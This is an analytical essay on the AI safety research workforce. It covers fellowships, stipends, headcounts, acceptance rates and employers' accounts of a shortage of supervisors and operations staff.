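# Growing the AI safety research workforce outside research organisations

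## Who does AI safety research, and who pays them

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including malfunctions, criminal misuse and systems that people can no longer control. The field grew out of philosophy. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning this concern into a technical agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective in ways its designers did not intend, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. The agenda has since widened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sorts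 current research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems already in use, and societal resilience, which means preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention misses.

Many people do AI safety research as employees, while others do it independently, on grants or in their free time. Charitable foundations pay for much of the work outside organisations, whereas researchers in most sciences get their funding through a university or a company. This difference is probably due in part to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), likely supplies well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what people in the field have published about hiring.

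### Jobs, fellowships, stipends and free time

A research organisation is a company safety team, nonprofit, government institute or university group that employs people to do AI safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Redwood Research and METR are nonprofits, the AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is at the University of California, Berkeley. The money may come from investors, donors or taxpayers, but the arrangement is much the same for employees. They receive a salary, usually with no end date (PhD students and postdoctoral researchers are the main exception). A manager agrees the work with them and notices when it goes wrong. The employer pays for the computing power, which many experiments need to run or train large models. Colleagues can catch mistakes and later write references.

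A fellowship is a fixed-term, paid programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, experienced researchers who guide a newcomer's research project without necessarily employing them. One of the best-known is MATS, which a nonprofit runs in Berkeley and London. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers 12 weeks at $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing power for technical projects. Mentors' time is scarcer, and in its 2025 *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS told fellows to expect at least one hour of it a week.

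Research managers support and supervise researchers' work but need not set its direction. At MATS they hold regular check-ins, help with stalled projects and advise on job applications. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, good research managers are hard to find, partly because people who care about the field would generally rather do research than manage it.

MATS reports that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months after the initial twelve weeks, with continued funding and mentorship. Under the terms in the 2025 FAQ, fellows who wanted to stay on had to raise that money from outside funders, so the fellowship now funds some of the work that separate grants used to fund.

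AI companies run fellowships too. Anthropic's lasts four months and gives fellows mentoring from its researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. It advertised pay of $3,850 a week for the May and July 2026 cohorts, more than twice the MATS rate, though MATS also covers housing. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot from September 2026 to February 2027, with mentors, a monthly payment and a desk in Berkeley. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's have no access to internal systems.

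Independent researchers do AI safety research without an employer, usually on a stipend. A stipend is a grant that covers one person's living costs for a fixed period, most often three to twelve months. For example, BlueDot, a British training organisation, currently offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on a move into AI safety or biosecurity. It has made 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million in total, an average of about $63,000. Grantees send weekly updates and talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot, so someone checks whether their plan still makes sense. But they are not BlueDot's employees or contractors, and those who find a full-time job return the unspent money.

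The researcher has to handle the rest, which includes budgeting for computing power, finding colleagues and working out who might one day write a reference. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an older account by someone who liked working this way, describes it as self-employment. The writer earned about $90,000 a year, chose the research agenda alone and spent around a day on each grant application. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* is less positive. Nobody sets the work or confirms that it is heading in the right direction, and the next grant may not come. Independent work requires research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and scope them without constant guidance. An employee who lacks it can rely on a manager's judgement for a few years.

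Funders can also find it awkward to support individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small grants, announced in August 2026 that it was shutting down. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* lists grants to individuals among those that caused legal difficulty. Some of the money reaches researchers through regranting instead, where a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to award as grants as they see fit. Recent awards on Manifund, a platform for such grants, range from $5,000 for an alignment seminar to $100,000 in bridge funding for a research group.

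Some people do AI safety research unpaid. SPAR, a part-time programme, matches them with mentors for about three months. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends it alongside MATS as a place to do a first project. In spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects, typically at 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors give 2 to 12 hours a week, depending on how many people they take on. SPAR can cover computing costs, but as of 2025 it did not pay the newcomers. Counting this labour requires converting it into full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among part-timers, so four people at ten hours a week make one FTE. Some part-timers work outside any programme. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews from 2026, mentions a professional who worked nights and weekends, without pay, to build tools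 for testing AI models.

### From an introductory course to the end of a fellowship

Marta, an invented example, is a software engineer who has read about AI risk and wants to work on it. She starts with BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course. For six weeks she reads, writes and joins a weekly discussion with about eight others. She finishes knowing the main research areas and a few people, but has little to show an employer, so she spends ten hours a week after work that spring on a SPAR project. From that she gets a short write-up and a mentor who will vouch for her.

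She needs a reference from the mentor for the next step. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports providing two references and doing about 22 hours of work for MATS alone, including a coding test and a work test, without receiving an offer. The general form has since become shorter. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, even though it projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026.

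Marta gets into the fellowship on her second attempt. She now has a mentor, an office and other fellows to argue with. She writes a research plan, presents a poster, wins an extension and co-writes a paper. She then applies for jobs, with her funding due to end in June. The organisation she likes best has one opening and several hundred applicants, and another wants someone who can already supervise others.

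She could ask for a stipend. BlueDot aims to decide on applications in about two weeks. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* takes applications all year and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes Bryce Cai, a startup founder who received a grant for three to six months of retraining. Cai dropped the original plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered an internship, which turned into a full-time job. Cai estimates that in the counterfactual, without the grant, the move would have happened several months later, so the grant seems to have sped up the move more than caused it. Coefficient Giving chose which grantees to feature, so Cai's experience may be better than usual.

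Another fellowship would again provide a mentor and an office, but only for a fixed term. A fellowship run by a company can also serve as a long job interview. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time.

A PhD would give Marta a supervisor, several years of funding and a credential that employers outside the field also recognise. BlueDot generally doesn't fund PhDs because it thinks most people have a more direct route. Coefficient Giving does fund graduate study. One of its grantees, Alexandra Souly, went from a software job at Microsoft to the UK AI Security Institute by way of a BlueDot course, a master's degree and an internship at Berkeley.

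Marta might found an organisation and hire people herself. BlueDot offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects and organisations, and had made 19 at its last count. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that incubators and funders want founders with credibility in the field, which people usually earn through the same selective research programmes.

A researcher who cannot get funding may also leave the field. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, an older account, describes one such case. The writer had budgeted $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and savings for the gaps between grants, but left after being turned down by two funds and knowing of no organisation that would hire a remote worker. EA Funds cites the same risk as a reason to answer applicants quickly, since people who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

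### Three claims about people in this position

The argument for paying Marta to carry on outside an organisation rests on three claims: capable people go unused, research organisations cannot take them on quickly, and grants let them do useful work in the meantime. The argument holds only if all three are true, and some could easily be true without the others.

Long queues of applicants do not prove that capable people go unused. In the interviews behind *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Both accounts are believable, so whether capable people go unused depends on how many rejected applicants are like the candidates that hiring manager described. If few are, stipends mostly prolong an unsuccessful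 job search.

The claim about organisations concerns absorptive capacity, which is how many new people or how much new money a field can put to good use in a given time. Posts stay open for months although hundreds apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* emphasises a shortage of senior researchers who could guide juniors. EA Funds sees a shortage of organisations themselves, though it has an interest in that diagnosis because it raises money to start new ones. Hiring may also be slow because employers are cautious. Some people in the 2026 interviews described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Such delays are partly a choice, and changing hiring practices might reduce them more than a grant to somebody outside these organisations would.

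Whether grants lead to useful work depends on what would have happened without them, and on what counts as useful. A stipend might lead to a good paper, make someone a better researcher, or only give them time to find a job. It might also fund six months of work on a question that a manager would have talked the researcher out of in the first week. In that case, the money could do more as part of a research manager's salary.

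Success after a grant is hard to interpret because funders choose applicants they expect to do well. If a grantee later gets a research job, the grant may have helped, or the grantee might have got the job anyway. A controlled trial could separate these explanations, for instance by choosing at random among applicants near the funding cutoff and tracking all of them, funded or not. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which covers about three years of posts and documents, cites no such trial of stipends or fellowships.

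The remaining evidence is partial, and each kind has its own weakness. Counts of applicants and posts show how many people want jobs and how many jobs exist, but they reveal little about the applicants' ability. Employers can explain why they turned someone down but seldom learn what that person did next. Funders' records are more reliable on payments than on results, and the researchers who answer surveys tend to be those who stayed in the field. Studies of other sciences can draw on longer histories, but those labour markets may work differently. A model's results depend on the assumptions its builder chose. Documents of one kind also tend to share errors. Much of the published material on hiring comes from a few sources, chiefly MATS and the staff of Coefficient Giving, so a dozen documents that agree may reflect the views of only one or two organisations. Sorting the evidence by kind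 makes this overlap easier to notice.

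## Counts of researchers, posts and applicants

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, is the most detailed headcount of the field. McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. A similar exercise in 2022 gave 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

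### How McAleese counted

McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of FTEs. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active, with 604 FTEs between them. Six organisations account for about a third of the total: the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29), a company working on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. University groups make up roughly a fifth of the total.

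He then plotted the totals for each year since 2010 and fitted curves to them. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%, while both grew by about 30% a year on the non-technical side.

These growth rates are less reliable than the headcount. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been the size it was in 2025, which inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. For example, Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the data from 2010 onwards. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high.

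The same assumption means that the data cannot show growth within existing organisations. All the growth comes from new organisations, which are counted at full size from the start. By the founding dates in the table, organisations started in 2023 added 136 FTEs, those started in 2024 added 83, and those started in the first nine months of 2025 added 24. Another reader thought the curve was levelling off, which McAleese attributed to the year being incomplete. That is part of the explanation, and very young organisations are also small and easy to miss. But the 21% figure comes from a curve fitted to fifteen years, and the most recent years don't follow it closely.

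### Who is missing from the headcount

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many academics do the same research without the label. The table listed the center at 10 FTEs, but the researcher would have said 18. It also left out Chinese groups and "responsible AI" initiatives at American universities. McAleese accepted the main point and said he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He considered adding an "other" category and asked readers to send him organisations he had missed.

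In an earlier comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese guessed that the number of academics working on safety had grown faster than the number of people in new organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* supports that guess. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia was "not hurting for students".

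Some of the errors are overcounts. The non-technical list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each organisation and could lower this one. The estimate of 500 non-technical FTEs is therefore less reliable than the estimate of 604 technical FTEs.

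One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were all higher in his 2025 version than in his 2022 version, as if the earlier version had missed people. If that pattern continued, the reader estimated, the 2025 count was too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese had added organisations, which fits this explanation, but he had also changed his method. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, which gives lower numbers for the early years. Doubling the 2025 count is therefore near the upper limit of what the evidence supports.

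The technical table includes almost no independent researchers. Only two of its rows are individuals, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, and Yampolskiy is a professor. Someone on a six-month stipend has no team page to be counted from. The table also seems to leave out fellows, since it gives MATS 20 FTEs and a single MATS cohort has about 120 fellows. If 2,000 fellows a year each worked full-time for three months, they would add 500 FTEs, nearly as much as the whole technical count. The true figure is lower because some programmes are part-time, but people without jobs in the field evidently account for a good deal of its research time.

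Nobody appears to have updated the count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls for someone to publish a reasonably reliable 2026 headcount, and the latest high-quality estimate its author had found was from 2023. At 21% growth, McAleese's 604 would have become about 730 by September 2026.

### Applicants and fellowship places

The best public figures on applicants come from MATS. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Further automated scoring cut the pool to 804, who then applied to particular mentors. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made 126 offers, so 5.7% of applicants got one.

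MATS's scoring favoured applicants who were already close to the field. For empirical projects, research skills counted for half the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they wanted, which put good researchers from other sciences at a large disadvantage.

The other 63 people on the mentors' lists went onto a waiting list. They are directly relevant to whether capable people go unused, because an experienced researcher had looked at their work and was willing to consider taking them. Their number was half the number of offers, which is a lot for one cohort, but far smaller than the 2,077 applicants who got no offer. Mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names, in which case 63 is too low. Some of the 63 probably found a place elsewhere.

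MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. The 2026 figure suggests that competition has since eased a little, if MATS calculated both rates in the same way. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, gives its rate as about 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and describes rates below 5% as very common. It had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025. If places grow as fast as applications, the acceptance rate doesn't change even though many more people get in.

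With a 4% acceptance rate, more than 4% of would-be researchers may get an offer, because the rate describes applications and people send several, as the applicant in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* did. Someone who applied to five programmes with a 4% chance at each would have an 18% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent (1 − 0.96⁵). They aren't independent, because programmes look for similar things and the strongest applicants collect several offers, so the chance is lower than 18% for a typical applicant and much higher for a strong one.

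*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that a programme is full. These fellowships are limited by the standard they set, or by their ability to recognise who meets it. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers little time for each. MATS accepted 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for winter 2026, so it might not need to find more volunteers to mentor if it added places, although it may have had good reasons to reject the others.

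The supply of programmes is still growing, and some of the new ones are for experienced people. The November additions to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) include a paid Anthropic residency for established technical leaders and M3, a fellowship for senior security professionals.

### New posts against finishing fellows

In the simplest comparison, 21% annual growth on McAleese's figure of 604 technical FTEs would add about 127 posts a year. Between 2,000 and 2,500 technical fellows are due to finish in 2026, or 16 to 20 for each new post.

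This ratio is probably much too high, because the figure for fellows is a count of completed fellowships, and some people complete more than one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* arranges programmes in a grid by how ready an applicant should be, with MATS and the company fellowships at the top, so an ambitious newcomer might well complete two or three of them in turn. In one look at alumni, over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni that could help to estimate this overlap, but its coverage is uneven, with over 200 profiles from MATS and 11 from IAPS, a policy institute.

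Many fellows are not looking for a job when they finish, because they return to their degrees or continue their projects. Pivotal reports in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* that 70% of recent fellows were on funded extensions of up to six months. Extensions only postpone the job search, so each year's job-seekers include people whose fellowships ended some time before.

On the employers' side, the figure of 127 covers only growth, but organisations also replace people who leave. A researcher who moves from METR to Anthropic opens one post and fills another, so the number of openings for newcomers doesn't change, while a researcher who leaves the field adds one. Universities and companies outside McAleese's list also hire.

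The table below shows how much the ratio changes under different assumptions. The doubled field size is the upper end of the undercount that McAleese's reader suggested. Two figures are invented for illustration: the share of staff who leave the field each year (10%) and the share of fellows who want a technical safety job (half).

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Openings a year | Fellows looking | Fellows per opening |
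|---|---|---|---|
| 604 FTEs growing at 21% | 127 | 2,000–2,500 | 16–20 |
| The field is twice as large | 254 | 2,000–2,500 | 8–10 |
| 10% of staff leave the field and employers replace them | 375 | 2,000–2,500 | 5–7 |
| Half of fellows want one of these jobs | 375 | 1,000–1,250 | about 3 |

Fellows outnumber openings in every row, but how much a stipend would help depends heavily on the ratio. With three fellows per opening, it might support a good researcher until the next hiring round, but with twenty, most recipients would still not have a research job when the money ran out.

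Some considerations raise the ratio again. Fellows compete with PhD graduates, experienced engineers and people who already work in the field. The 604 FTEs include staff at MATS and Constellation, who mostly support other people's research, so not all new posts are for researchers. Fellows' skills may also not match the posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis which found that nearly half of the AI-company positions on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, which very few programmes teach. And if new organisations kept forming at the 2025 pace, they would create fewer posts than the fitted curve implies, unless existing organisations made up the difference.

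The same calculation gives quite a different result for policy and governance. Growth of 30% on 500 FTEs gives 150 new posts a year, and the review's best guess is that governance fellowships produce fellows in the mid-hundreds, or roughly three or four per new post before any adjustment. However, these posts are harder to move between, because many are tied to Washington or Brussels and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

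### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Publications provide a check on the headcount, because a search can find a paper whether or not its author has an employer. A 2026 project, supported by a small grant from BlueDot, covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as being about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

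Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count was already 999 before NeurIPS had taken place, and safety's share of accepted papers was 8.3%, up from 0.3% in 2019. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of papers grew more than sevenfold, while 21% annual growth in researchers would give an increase of less than 50%. A gap this wide is hard to explain unless many authors work outside the organisations McAleese counted. AI tools may also have helped people write more papers each, and researchers may have started to describe older kinds of work as safety.

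Affiliations also indicate that most of the growth comes from outside the established safety organisations, although these publish more every year. The project searched the full texts of 2,328 papers for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and found a verified link in about 600. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed perhaps 10% of affiliations, far too few to change this finding. A more serious doubt is whether all the papers should count as safety research. They include 298 on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), some of whose authors may have had no interest in the risks that safety funders worry about.

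MATS was credited with the most papers (48), ahead of Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). This ranking is partly a result of the counting rules, which credited a fellowship even if it appeared only in a paper's acknowledgements, but a company only if its own staff had led the work. Counting every affiliation puts Google DeepMind first with 107 papers, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Company researchers often co-write or mentor work that other people lead, so the same paper can count as both a newcomer's and a company's.

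Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. The 10 papers are not a full measure of what the Long-Term Future Fund's many small grants to individuals produced. These conferences exclude workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, where a great deal of safety research appears, and a stipend that helped someone get a job would not show up in the acknowledgements.

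### What fellowships offer to teach

Fellowship topics show where senior researchers want newcomers to work. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg gathered projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes. After months of applying for short-term AI safety research jobs, mostly without success, Garg had come to see each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

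These lists record what mentors offer, which may differ from what employers need or what fellows end up doing. The themes also overlap, so a tally by theme would count some projects more than once. SPAR (2026) listed 137 projects for the spring, and one of them, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, is tagged as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

Fellowship projects and conference papers don't always cover the same subjects. Interpretability is the largest subject at the conferences, with 657 papers since 2019. AI control, the study of how to keep a system from doing harm even if it is trying to, has nine. Yet control is one of SPAR's tags, and *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists a mentor from Redwood Research who runs control evaluations. A fellow who chooses control may finish with a preprint or a forum post, which an employer who judges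 applicants by conference papers could easily overlook.

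## Employers' accounts of why research organisations grow slowly

Fellows outnumber openings, but that count doesn't explain why research organisations don't create more posts. Since 2024, several groups have asked employers for the reason, and employers have repeatedly cited a shortage of people who can supervise others.

### Who answered the questions

MATS ran the first large set of interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, summarises 31 conversations of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others whom the interviewers regarded as key figures. The interviewers promised anonymity and reported only a distilled consensus, so readers can't tell how many people held a given view. They had too little data on governance organisations to include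 them. The field has changed enough since then that the study is mainly useful as a baseline.

John Teichman of MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, aiming for a mix of companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the conversations concerned technical work. Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions, and it gives no figures for vacancies, how long they stayed open or how new hires performed. MATS also has a stake in the answers, because it trains people these employers might hire and asks donors to fund the training. This is a reason to discount its conclusions about the value of fellowships. There is less reason to doubt the shortage of supervisors, because that finding is awkward for a programme that trains mostly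 junior researchers.

The 2026 interviews with career changers covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 leaders and recruitment specialists. The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government, consulting and technology. Most came forward through the interviewers' previous article, which described how hard it is to enter the field from outside, so they were probably more frustrated than the average applicant. The interviewers did not separate people who had found a job from people still looking.

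None of the three studies followed rejected applicants, so they largely miss good people whom employers turned away by mistake. Nobody has checked the employers' forecasts. When a reader asked how the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not assessed this, though the broad types of role still seemed right to him.

### Too few people to supervise

According to Teichman's interviewees, a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse. An organisation that has money for ten more researchers but nobody free to supervise them would therefore be unwise to hire ten juniors.

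A co-author of the 2024 study estimated in a comment that each new manager makes room for 5 to 10 further hires. Many interviewees had asked for about 50 people to run experiments, 10 to manage them and one or two to set new research directions. On those figures, one unfilled management post can hold up half a dozen others. A reader from Anthropic's interpretability team said the team expected management capacity to limit its growth, but had struggled to find someone who had worked in research or engineering, liked managing people and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda.

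The author replied that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would probably ask less of supervisors, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people management from research leadership. How many supervisors are available therefore depends partly on how an employer defines the job. A research lead who also handles performance reviews, logistics and stalled projects can supervise fewer people than one who shares that work with a research manager.

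In 2024 the shortage affected some organisations much more than others. When yams and colleagues tested the common claim that AI safety lacks research leaders, they concluded that it was only partly right. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money rather than managers, because their founders could manage everyone. The need for managers became strong at around 20 staff, but even then employers often valued people skills more than research ideas. By late 2025, Teichman described a shortage of supervisors as a major bottleneck for technical organisations in general. Organisations had grown in the meantime, which could explain the difference, but the two studies also interviewed different people.

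Employers respond by looking for people who need little supervision. Teichman's interviewees mostly wanted experienced researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute straight away. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes much the same preference among organisations working on research, policy and communications. These organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. Some of the shortage they described is therefore a shortage of candidates at the salaries they offered, and higher pay might ease it.

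Job advertisements fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and from a single day, and it excludes posts that employers fill through their contacts without advertising.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), which summarises a survey of 38 leaders of organisations, is more encouraging. It reports that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship can be enough for many jobs. The summary may lean towards good news, because Barnes wrote it for a newsletter that encourages readers to apply. Several respondents also made an exception for technical research, which most fellowships prepare people for, so the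 demand for seniority is probably strongest in the work that attracts the most newcomers.

No single employer has much reason to change this. Juniors become supervisors by working under one for a few years, but an organisation that trains them may then lose them to a company that pays twice as much. Each employer would therefore rather hire people trained elsewhere. Teichman's interviewees also expected AI agents to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years, which makes training juniors seem even less worthwhile.

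A further obstacle at AI companies is that outsiders cannot practise building safety methods into products, since that work exists only inside the companies. MATS distinguishes this work from research on new safety methods. In product work, a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill many of these jobs from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems.

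Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. More training or a better reference would not help an applicant to one of these teams. A stipend might help, but only if the organisation approved the post before the money ran out. Teichman did not report how many organisations were in this position.

### References from trusted colleagues

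An employer with no supervision to spare wants to know how someone works before hiring them. According to MATS, employers give the most weight to having worked with the candidate themselves, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has, and less to credentials, interviews or even publications. They put little faith in ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A recommendation is much more informative when it comes from a mentor who has supervised many fellows and whose past recommendations the employer can compare with how those people turned out.

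*Building a high talent density organization*, internal advice for staff at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, argues that an advertisement is unlikely to reach the best candidates, who mostly aren't looking for a job. It advises staff to hire through their own networks instead, ask programmes such as MATS for shortlists, and ask well-connected people who is best at a particular skill. Staff should also ask anyone who turns the job down for further names. The author had doubted that this would work, but it produced many useful calls. The main drawback of hiring this way is how much of leaders' time it takes. The author cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who advises founders to spend between a third and half of their working week on hiring.

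Searching through contacts may well find better people than advertising would, but it misses good researchers whom none of the contacts has heard of. Independent researchers are especially likely to be missed, because a stipend can fund six months of good work that nobody else is able to vouch for. A fellowship almost always gives the newcomer at least one mentor who can do so. If MATS is right about references, regular contact with an established researcher may improve a grantee's job prospects more than a few extra months of funding.

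Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues in 2024 that they saw plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals in a few promising research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Someone working on an established agenda is also more likely to have readers inside organisations who can judge the result.

### Operations staff, managers and founders

Organisations also need people who do no research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, employers in two recent surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. The respondents in Barnes's summary also named chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, along with people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens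 who know about AI.

Without a head of operations, a founder or researcher has to run hiring rounds, set salaries and decide who reports to whom, so other posts stay empty too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that one good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that planned to grow from about 40 to 80 staff in a year, or roughly one hire every nine days.

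In the summer of 2026, a recruiter who matches experienced people to safety organisations looked into 27 searches for senior operations staff. Employers had filled 7 of them in the previous six months, about half without advertising. Many searches had attracted hundreds of applicants. In the worst cases, a search had taken up the equivalent of one full-time person's work for months in a team of fewer than ten.

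These employers seldom ask for research experience when they hire leaders. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which has the same author as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, examines three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of the 349 leadership jobs, 52% were labelled as needing management skills and 36% operations, but only 8.6% research. The board labels each job with only its most important skills, so many of the others may still have required some understanding of research. Even so, the figures suggest that promoting good researchers is a poor way to fill most leadership jobs.

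80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers don't hire the many people outside the field who can manage and run organisations. First, senior staff make decisions that depend on the organisation's view of AI. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years, for example, will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity. Second, employers want people who will fit in and enjoy the work. Third, learning about the field takes time, and existing staff feel too busy to teach. Familiarity with the field matters less for jobs with clear limits, such as setting up IT systems.

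Employers disagree about how long the learning takes. Before the 2026 study, its interviewers gathered eight accounts from organisations, most of which worked on governance or field-building. Several of these people thought that an experienced manager could learn enough in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. Another argued that a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle as a research manager. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that organisations often hired managers with little prior exposure to AI safety. If weeks are enough, employers could fill many of these posts by setting aside time for induction. A few already run reading groups and send new staff to conferences.

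A separate problem is that people are reluctant to manage programmes as well as research, according to an expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours. Researchers get public credit through their papers, but hardly anyone outside the organisation sees an operations director's work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that leading a safety organisation often brings no more reward than technical research, despite the extra risk and responsibility.

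The evidence on founders is much thinner. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told 80,000 Hours that the field lacks them, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data to confirm this and no incubator that had reported a shortage. Interviews with employers are a poor way to settle the question, because an existing organisation has no vacancy for the founder of a different one, however useful that second organisation might be. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In 2024, small organisations wanted hardly any more people with their own research agendas, since most had formed around one founder's vision.

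### Eight stages in eight months

One senior professional in the 2026 interviews went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another professional completed weeks of applications and tests, but the final interviewer did not know about the earlier submission. Work tests that required several days on site were hard for people who needed a visa or could not leave their current job.

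Employers are also overloaded with applications. One organisation received 670 for a single post. Estimates of how long a reviewer spends on each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At five minutes each, 670 applications would take about 56 hours to read. AI has made written applications less informative. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. When employers learn so little from a written application, they can either add more tests or rely more on people they know, and both make the process harder for unknown applicants.

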